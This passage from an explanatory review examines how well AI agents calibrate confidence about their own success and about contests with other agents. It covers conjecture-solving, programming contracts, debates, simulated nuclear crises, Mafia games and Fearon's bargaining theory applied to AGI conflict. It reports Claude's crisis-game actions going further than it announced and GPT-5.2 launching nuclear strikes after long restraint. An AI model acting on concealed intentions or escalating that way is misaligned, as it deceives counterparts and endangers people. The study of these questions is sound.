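| 0.80–0.89 | 8 | 0.825 | 3 (38%) |
| 0.90–0.99 | 1 | 0.900 | 0 |

The Brier score was 0.351. A constant forecast of 10% would have scored 0.093.

Some of this is due to how the list was made. Suppose a model's estimates are right on average over all open conjectures, but individual estimates are often too high or too low, so that some problems with a 10% chance get an estimate of 60%. A list of only the problems rated 50% or higher will include many of the overestimates and leave out most of the underestimates. The model will then look badly overconfident even though it does not overestimate its chances in general. A calibrated model would still pass this test, because it would solve about 60% of the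 problems it rated at 60%. The study therefore shows that this model's high estimates are far too high, but not that it overestimates its chances on conjectures as a whole.

The request for exactly 100 problems may have inflated the estimates further. If the model had considered only 20 conjectures promising, it would have had to overrate 80 others to fill the list, and nearly half of the estimates are just above the required 50%. But the request can't fully explain the overestimates, because the model also solved only 6 (23%) of the 26 conjectures it rated 70% or higher, for which its average estimate was 76%. Khaitan and colleagues report that it repeatedly mistook a plausible first reduction of a problem for a nearly complete proof.

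### Right order, wrong level

The estimates still ranked the conjectures usefully, with an AUROC of 0.714. The model solved 24% of the problems it rated 75% or higher and 7% of the others. The evidence is thin because the model solved only nine problems, which gives the AUROC a standard error of about 0.10, and several of those nine were closely related.

A mathematician choosing which problems to give the model first only needs it to rank them correctly, but an agent deciding whether to attempt a problem at all also needs accurate probabilities. If each success earned $1 and each failure cost $1, an agent relying on the model's estimates would have attempted all 87 conjectures and lost $69. It would still have lost $9 if it had attempted only the 17 that the model rated most likely to succeed.

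Barkan and colleagues offered models nine programming contracts in a row, chosen so that each model could complete about half, and told them the result of every contract they accepted. The models' decisions were roughly rational given their estimates of their chances of success, but those estimates were too high, so they accepted too many contracts. GPT-4.1 barely changed its behavior after repeated failures, and its profit stayed near zero. Claude Sonnet 3.5 learned to decline about half of the contracts, and its profits rose. It had become more cautious, which let it profit from its existing ability to tell easy contracts from hard ones, even though that ability had not improved.

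Training can also correct an agent's overall level of confidence. Hathidara (2026), in *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, trained a 7-billion-parameter agent on simulated household tasks, scoring the confidence it stated at every step against the attempt's final outcome. Training reduced ECE from 0.42 to below 0.12 without lowering the agent's success rate. The reward was not strictly proper, because it also encouraged the agent to avoid extreme values or to vary its estimates. In one version, an agent with a 10% chance of success would maximize its expected reward by stating 21%.

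The trained agent mainly learned which tasks it tends to fail, and it could recognize them from the first step. It was much worse at telling good and bad attempts at the same task apart. Yax and colleagues found something similar on exam questions, where models learned how often they were right on familiar topics but could not detect their own consistent errors on new topics.

### Models that underrate themselves

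Recent models instead underestimate their ability when asked about it in general. In *LLMs don't know who they are*, a short report of quick experiments from December, Variengien (2026) asked frontier models to estimate their own scores on an index that Epoch AI compiles from many benchmarks. The recent models guessed too low, and Claude Fable 5.2 gave itself about the same score as Haiku 5.5, a much smaller model. Web access and tools for testing themselves barely changed the estimates. Most of the change came when a model worked out how recent its training data was and inferred that it must be a newer model.

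Variengien suggests that these self-descriptions come mainly from text about earlier models. A model's training data describes what its predecessors could do, and the model seems not to remember the many hard tasks it solved during reinforcement learning. Consistent with this, *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) found that what models say about themselves is largely generic, and it did not detect better self-knowledge in more capable models. Models also lack some basic facts about their own work. In *Can LLMs Perceive Time?* (2026), models asked which of two tasks would take them longer did no better than chance when the task that looked more complex was not the slower one.

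An agent can rate its general ability low and still be highly confident on particular tasks if the two judgments have different sources. The reviewers who approved faulty patches and the model that overrated its conjectures seem to have judged how promising the work looked, not how often such work succeeds. If stated confidence depends on appearances, it will stay roughly the same as agents improve. Overconfidence would then shrink as success rates rise, and could turn into underconfidence, even though the agents had become no better at judging their own chances.

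## Are AI agents calibrated about contests with other agents?

An agent that overrates its chances on a solo task usually just fails at it. In a dispute with another agent, the same mistake can lead both sides to fight over something they would have been better off dividing.

Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, worked out the logic for states. Fighting is costly, so both sides gain by agreeing beforehand on a split that reflects the likely result. Suppose A and B dispute a divisible prize of 100. A fight would cost each of them 10, and the winner would take everything. If each side expects to win half the time, fighting is worth 50 − 10 = 40 to each, so both would accept any split that gives each at least 40. But if A expects to win with a probability of 70% and B with 60%, A demands at least 60 and B at least 50. Those demands add up to 110, so no split satisfies both.

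If A and B put their own chances at *p* and *r*, the prize is worth *V*, and fighting costs them $c_A$ and $c_B$, no deal is possible when

$$(p + r - 1)\,V > c_A + c_B.$$

In the example, the left side is 30 and the right side is 20. If fighting cost each party 20 instead, the same estimates would lead them to demand 50 and 40, which leaves room for a deal. The amount of overconfidence that still allows a deal therefore depends on the cost of fighting relative to the prize.

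### The premise about capable agents

The claim that capable agents would never fight through misperception assumes that they would not misjudge the evidence. Fearon makes the same assumption. Following the game theorist John Harsanyi, he defines rationality so that two agents with the same information must reach the same estimate. He finds it plausible that leaders with the same facts might still disagree because war is complicated, but he classes this as bounded rationality and sets it aside. His theory identifies the causes of war that remain when nobody misjudges the evidence, and it offers no reason to think that any real agent meets that standard.

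Clifton, Martin and DiGiovanni (2022), in *When does technical work to reduce AGI conflict make a difference?*, apply a similar analysis to artificial general intelligences (AGIs). In one post in the series, *When would AGIs engage in conflict?*, Clifton argues that even very capable AGIs might get into conflicts that harm all of them. He lists three main causes: private information, an inability to make credible promises, and commitments to incompatible demands. The list leaves out plain overconfidence because it covers only rational agents, so Clifton is not disputing that capable agents judge their odds well. He does warn that early AGIs might be able to start destructive conflicts before they can closely examine their opponents or their own reasoning.

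### Debates between language models

*When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win* (Prasad and Nguyen, 2025) tests the premise most directly. Ten language models argued policy motions against each other in 60 debates, with three speeches per side. After each speech, the models privately stated their chance of winning. Only one side can win a debate, so calibrated debaters' estimates must average 50%, whatever each side knows. Prasad and Nguyen then repeated the experiment with models debating identical copies of themselves.

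| Opponent | After opening | After rebuttal | After closing | Debates where both sides ended above 75% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A different model | 72.9% | 77.7% | 83.3% | 61.7% |
| An identical copy | 64.1% | 69.1% | 75.2% | 35.0% |
| An identical copy, with figures made public | 63.5% | 69.4% | 74.2% | 33.3% |
| An identical copy, with the 50% odds given | 50.0% | 55.8% | 57.1% | 0% |

The rise in confidence during the debate is as much a sign of overconfidence as its level. A strong rebuttal can improve one side's chances only by reducing the other's, so average confidence should stay at 50% throughout. If two parties bargaining over a prize each put their chances of winning a fight at 83%, they could settle only if fighting would cost each of them at least a third of the prize's value.

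A debater might have some reason to expect to win against a different model, but it has none against a copy of itself, and the prompt described the opponent as equally capable. Another possible explanation is that the models misunderstood the number. The prompt asked them to treat it as a bet in dollars, and a gambler with a 60% chance of winning at even odds maximizes expected profit by staking everything. But when the prompt gave even odds, the opening figures averaged exactly 50%, which suggests that the models did treat the number as a probability.

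Two calibrated forecasters with different information can both expect to win the same debate, and here neither side had seen the other's latest speech. Prasad and Nguyen therefore go too far when they call it logically impossible for both sides to be more than 75% sure of winning. But if both sides are calibrated, their average confidence across debates can't be too optimistic, so the averages are better evidence of miscalibration.

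The study could not establish which individual estimates were wrong. Its AI judges disagreed with each other and sometimes reversed their own verdicts on identical debates. The models it tested are also old, with Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o3-mini among the newest. Prasad and Nguyen found no link between overconfidence and model size, benchmark performance or reasoning training, but estimates varied between models. In debates against copies of themselves, Gemini 2.0 Flash initially put its chance of winning at 43% on average and a small DeepSeek model at 77%. Asking the models to consider why their opponent might win reduced the rise in their estimates over a debate to 3 points, but the final estimate was still 70%. By comparison, American college debaters in a study they cite put their own chances at 65% on average.

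### Predicting an opponent's next move

An agent in a conflict also has to predict what its opponent will do. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play 21 simulated nuclear crises. On every turn, each model predicted its opponent's next action, announced an action of its own, and then secretly chose what to do. Payne placed the 30 possible actions on a scale, which the models did not see, from complete surrender (−95) to strategic nuclear war (1000).

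| Model | Average error (points) | Average underestimate of opponent (points) | Forecasts within 50 points | Forecasts at least 200 points too low |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85 | −6 | 66% | 6% |
| GPT-5.2 | 97 | 43 | 59% | 11% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 149 | −55 | 51% | 8% |

GPT-5.2 predicted more restraint than its opponents showed, and Gemini predicted less. These figures measure accuracy and bias but not calibration, because they leave out the confidence that the models stated with each forecast. The scale also makes some forecasts look better than they were. It places every non-nuclear option, from a return to the starting line to all-out conventional war, between 0 and 100, so a model that predicted artillery exchanges and faced a general mobilization would still be within 50 points.

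The worst errors came when an opponent changed its behavior. GPT-5.2 was restrained in games without a deadline and lost all four it played against other models, but it won six of eight games with a deadline. In one of those six, it held back for 18 turns, and Gemini predicted a conventional offensive based on that record. GPT-5.2 instead ordered several tactical nuclear strikes, which the simulation's random accidents escalated to full nuclear war. The games with deadlines also had different scenarios, so the deadline may not explain the whole change.

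Claude's announcements were misleading in a different way. Its low-level actions matched its announcements 84% of the time, but 70% of its mid-level actions, which included nuclear threats, went further than it had announced. An opponent that learned how far to trust Claude at low stakes could have been badly wrong at high stakes. This is a form of distribution shift, and it is harder to handle because Claude can choose when the shift happens.

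### Hidden pieces and hidden roles

Two studies scored the probabilities that models stated about facts an opponent was hiding. *Confident at the moment of action* (Joshi, 2026) used a chess variant in which a player wins by capturing one secretly designated piece, and the opponent can switch the designation to another piece during the game. On each turn, the model chose a move and gave probabilities for which piece was designated. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite captured 62 pieces that it had given at least a 50% probability of being the designated one, and it was right once.

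The game was nearly unpredictable because the opponent, a simple program, switched pieces at almost random times. No predictor that Joshi tested reliably did better than spreading the probability evenly over the opponent's pieces. The model's failure to find the piece is therefore understandable, but it was still overconfident, since a calibrated player would have spread its probability too. Captures are also a biased sample, because a piece left open to capture is less likely to be the important one. But once switching was possible, Flash-Lite also did worse than an even spread across all turns.

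Joshi argues that the problem is specific to acting on hidden information, because about 99% of the excess Brier score at captures came from the high-confidence ones. But general overconfidence would produce the same pattern, because confident errors dominate any Brier score. Flash-Lite was also the worst calibrated of the fifteen models in *ConfidenceBench*. Stronger models seemed to do better at confident captures, with Gemini 3.1 Pro right on 4 of 8, but the samples are too small to establish a trend.

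In *MafiaScope*, Karpov, Grigorenko and Ayuyev (2026) studied AI agents playing Mafia, a party game in which a secret minority tries to avoid being voted out. After each public message, they questioned copies of the agents about the other players, so that the answers could not influence the game. In a batch of 30 games with a DeepSeek model, the ordinary players made 722 guesses about roles with at least 80% confidence. Their confidence in these guesses averaged 90%, but only 61% were right. Many of the guesses came from successive moments in the same game, so they are much weaker evidence than 722 independent guesses would be.

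The agents also overestimated how often others suspected them. In 5,301 comparisons, they predicted suspicion 1,105 times, but the other player's own answers showed it only 420 times. Part of this gap may come from counting a player as suspicious only if it labeled the agent as Mafia with at least 50% confidence, which excluded milder distrust. *The Confidence Game* (2026) found a similar bias when an agent reports its confidence and a user decides whether to delegate a task to it. When the user was certain to accept a high-confidence report, the agent's expected payoffs implied only a 68% chance of acceptance. Agents that underestimate others' trust might prepare for attacks that nobody is planning.

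### Forecasts that cause their own outcomes

Unlike an exam question, an opponent responds to what the model does. *Tracking Representations in LLM Reasoning Traces for Iterated Games* (2026) examined a model's beliefs about its opponent in repeated games where each player cooperates or defects. One opponent played tit-for-tat, which copies the other player's last move. In almost half of the rounds against it, the model ended with the wrong belief about its opponent. As mutual defections accumulated, the model increasingly mistook tit-for-tat for a player that always defects.

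Measuring calibration cannot reveal this error. If the model always defects, a tit-for-tat opponent will defect in return, and a forecast of near-certain defection will come true. The model is wrong only about what would have happened if it had cooperated, and its play never tests that belief. Two agents could therefore remain in a damaging conflict while accurately forecasting each other's behavior.

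*Beyond Successful Play* (2026) found that giving GPT-5.4 a correct belief about its opponent raised the share of its decisions that matched the best action from 66.7% to 96.3%. In negotiation, correct beliefs may not be enough. *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy* (Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues, 2026) tested agents that were told what their negotiating partners wanted. The agents represented those preferences accurately in their reasoning but did not reliably get better deals, and the opening offers strongly influenced the final terms.

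Contests also provide little data for learning calibration. An exam can quickly supply thousands of questions, but serious conflicts are rare, and a conflict between advanced AI systems would have no close precedent for estimating a base rate.

### Calibrated agents can still disagree

Calibration does not guarantee that two sides' estimates add up to 100% in a particular dispute. Suppose A and B each have a secret weapon that is equally likely to be good or poor. If the weapons are equally good, each side has a 50% chance of winning. If only one side has a good weapon, that side wins 80% of the time. A side that knows its own weapon is good, but knows nothing about the other's, should expect to win

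$$0.5 \times 50\% + 0.5 \times 80\% = 65\%.$$

A side with good weapons that gives itself a 65% chance of winning is calibrated, because such sides would win 65% of the time over all possible opponents. But when both sides have good weapons, both still put their chances at 65%. If the prize is worth 100 and fighting costs each side 10, each demands at least 55, so they cannot agree on a split. In all other cases, their minimum demands add up to 80 or less, so they can settle.

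If two agents fight only when no deal is possible, each will win half of its fights after predicting a 65% chance of winning. An observer who looked only at the fights would conclude that both agents were overconfident, even though their estimates were calibrated over all disputes.

Both sides could avoid this fight by revealing their weapons, since they would then agree on 50%. Fearon therefore argues that private information alone cannot explain war, and that something must also stop the parties from sharing it. In the example, a side with a poor weapon has a reason to bluff. Against a good weapon, its true chance is 20%, so a settlement would give it between 10 and 30 of the prize. If it convinces its opponent that its weapon is good, the opponent will accept as little as 40, leaving the bluffer up to 60. Each side therefore has reason to doubt the other's claims.

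Fearon's historical example is the 1904 war between Russia and Japan. Russian leaders were almost certain they would win, while the Japanese chief of staff put his side's chances at 50% if it attacked at once. Japan had better intelligence about Russian forces and knew more about the quality of its own army. Announcing this advantage would not have worked, because the Russians would have had no reason to believe it.

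Unlike states, AI systems might have a way around this problem. Clifton suggests that AGIs could let their opponents inspect copies of them, or reveal secrets only after the other side had committed not to exploit them. In the weapons example, a trustworthy inspection would leave both sides with an estimate of 50% and make a deal possible. But building systems that others can inspect may take time that an agent under threat does not have. Clifton also notes that an agent's willingness to fight may be so complex that an opponent could learn it only by running computationally intensive simulations.
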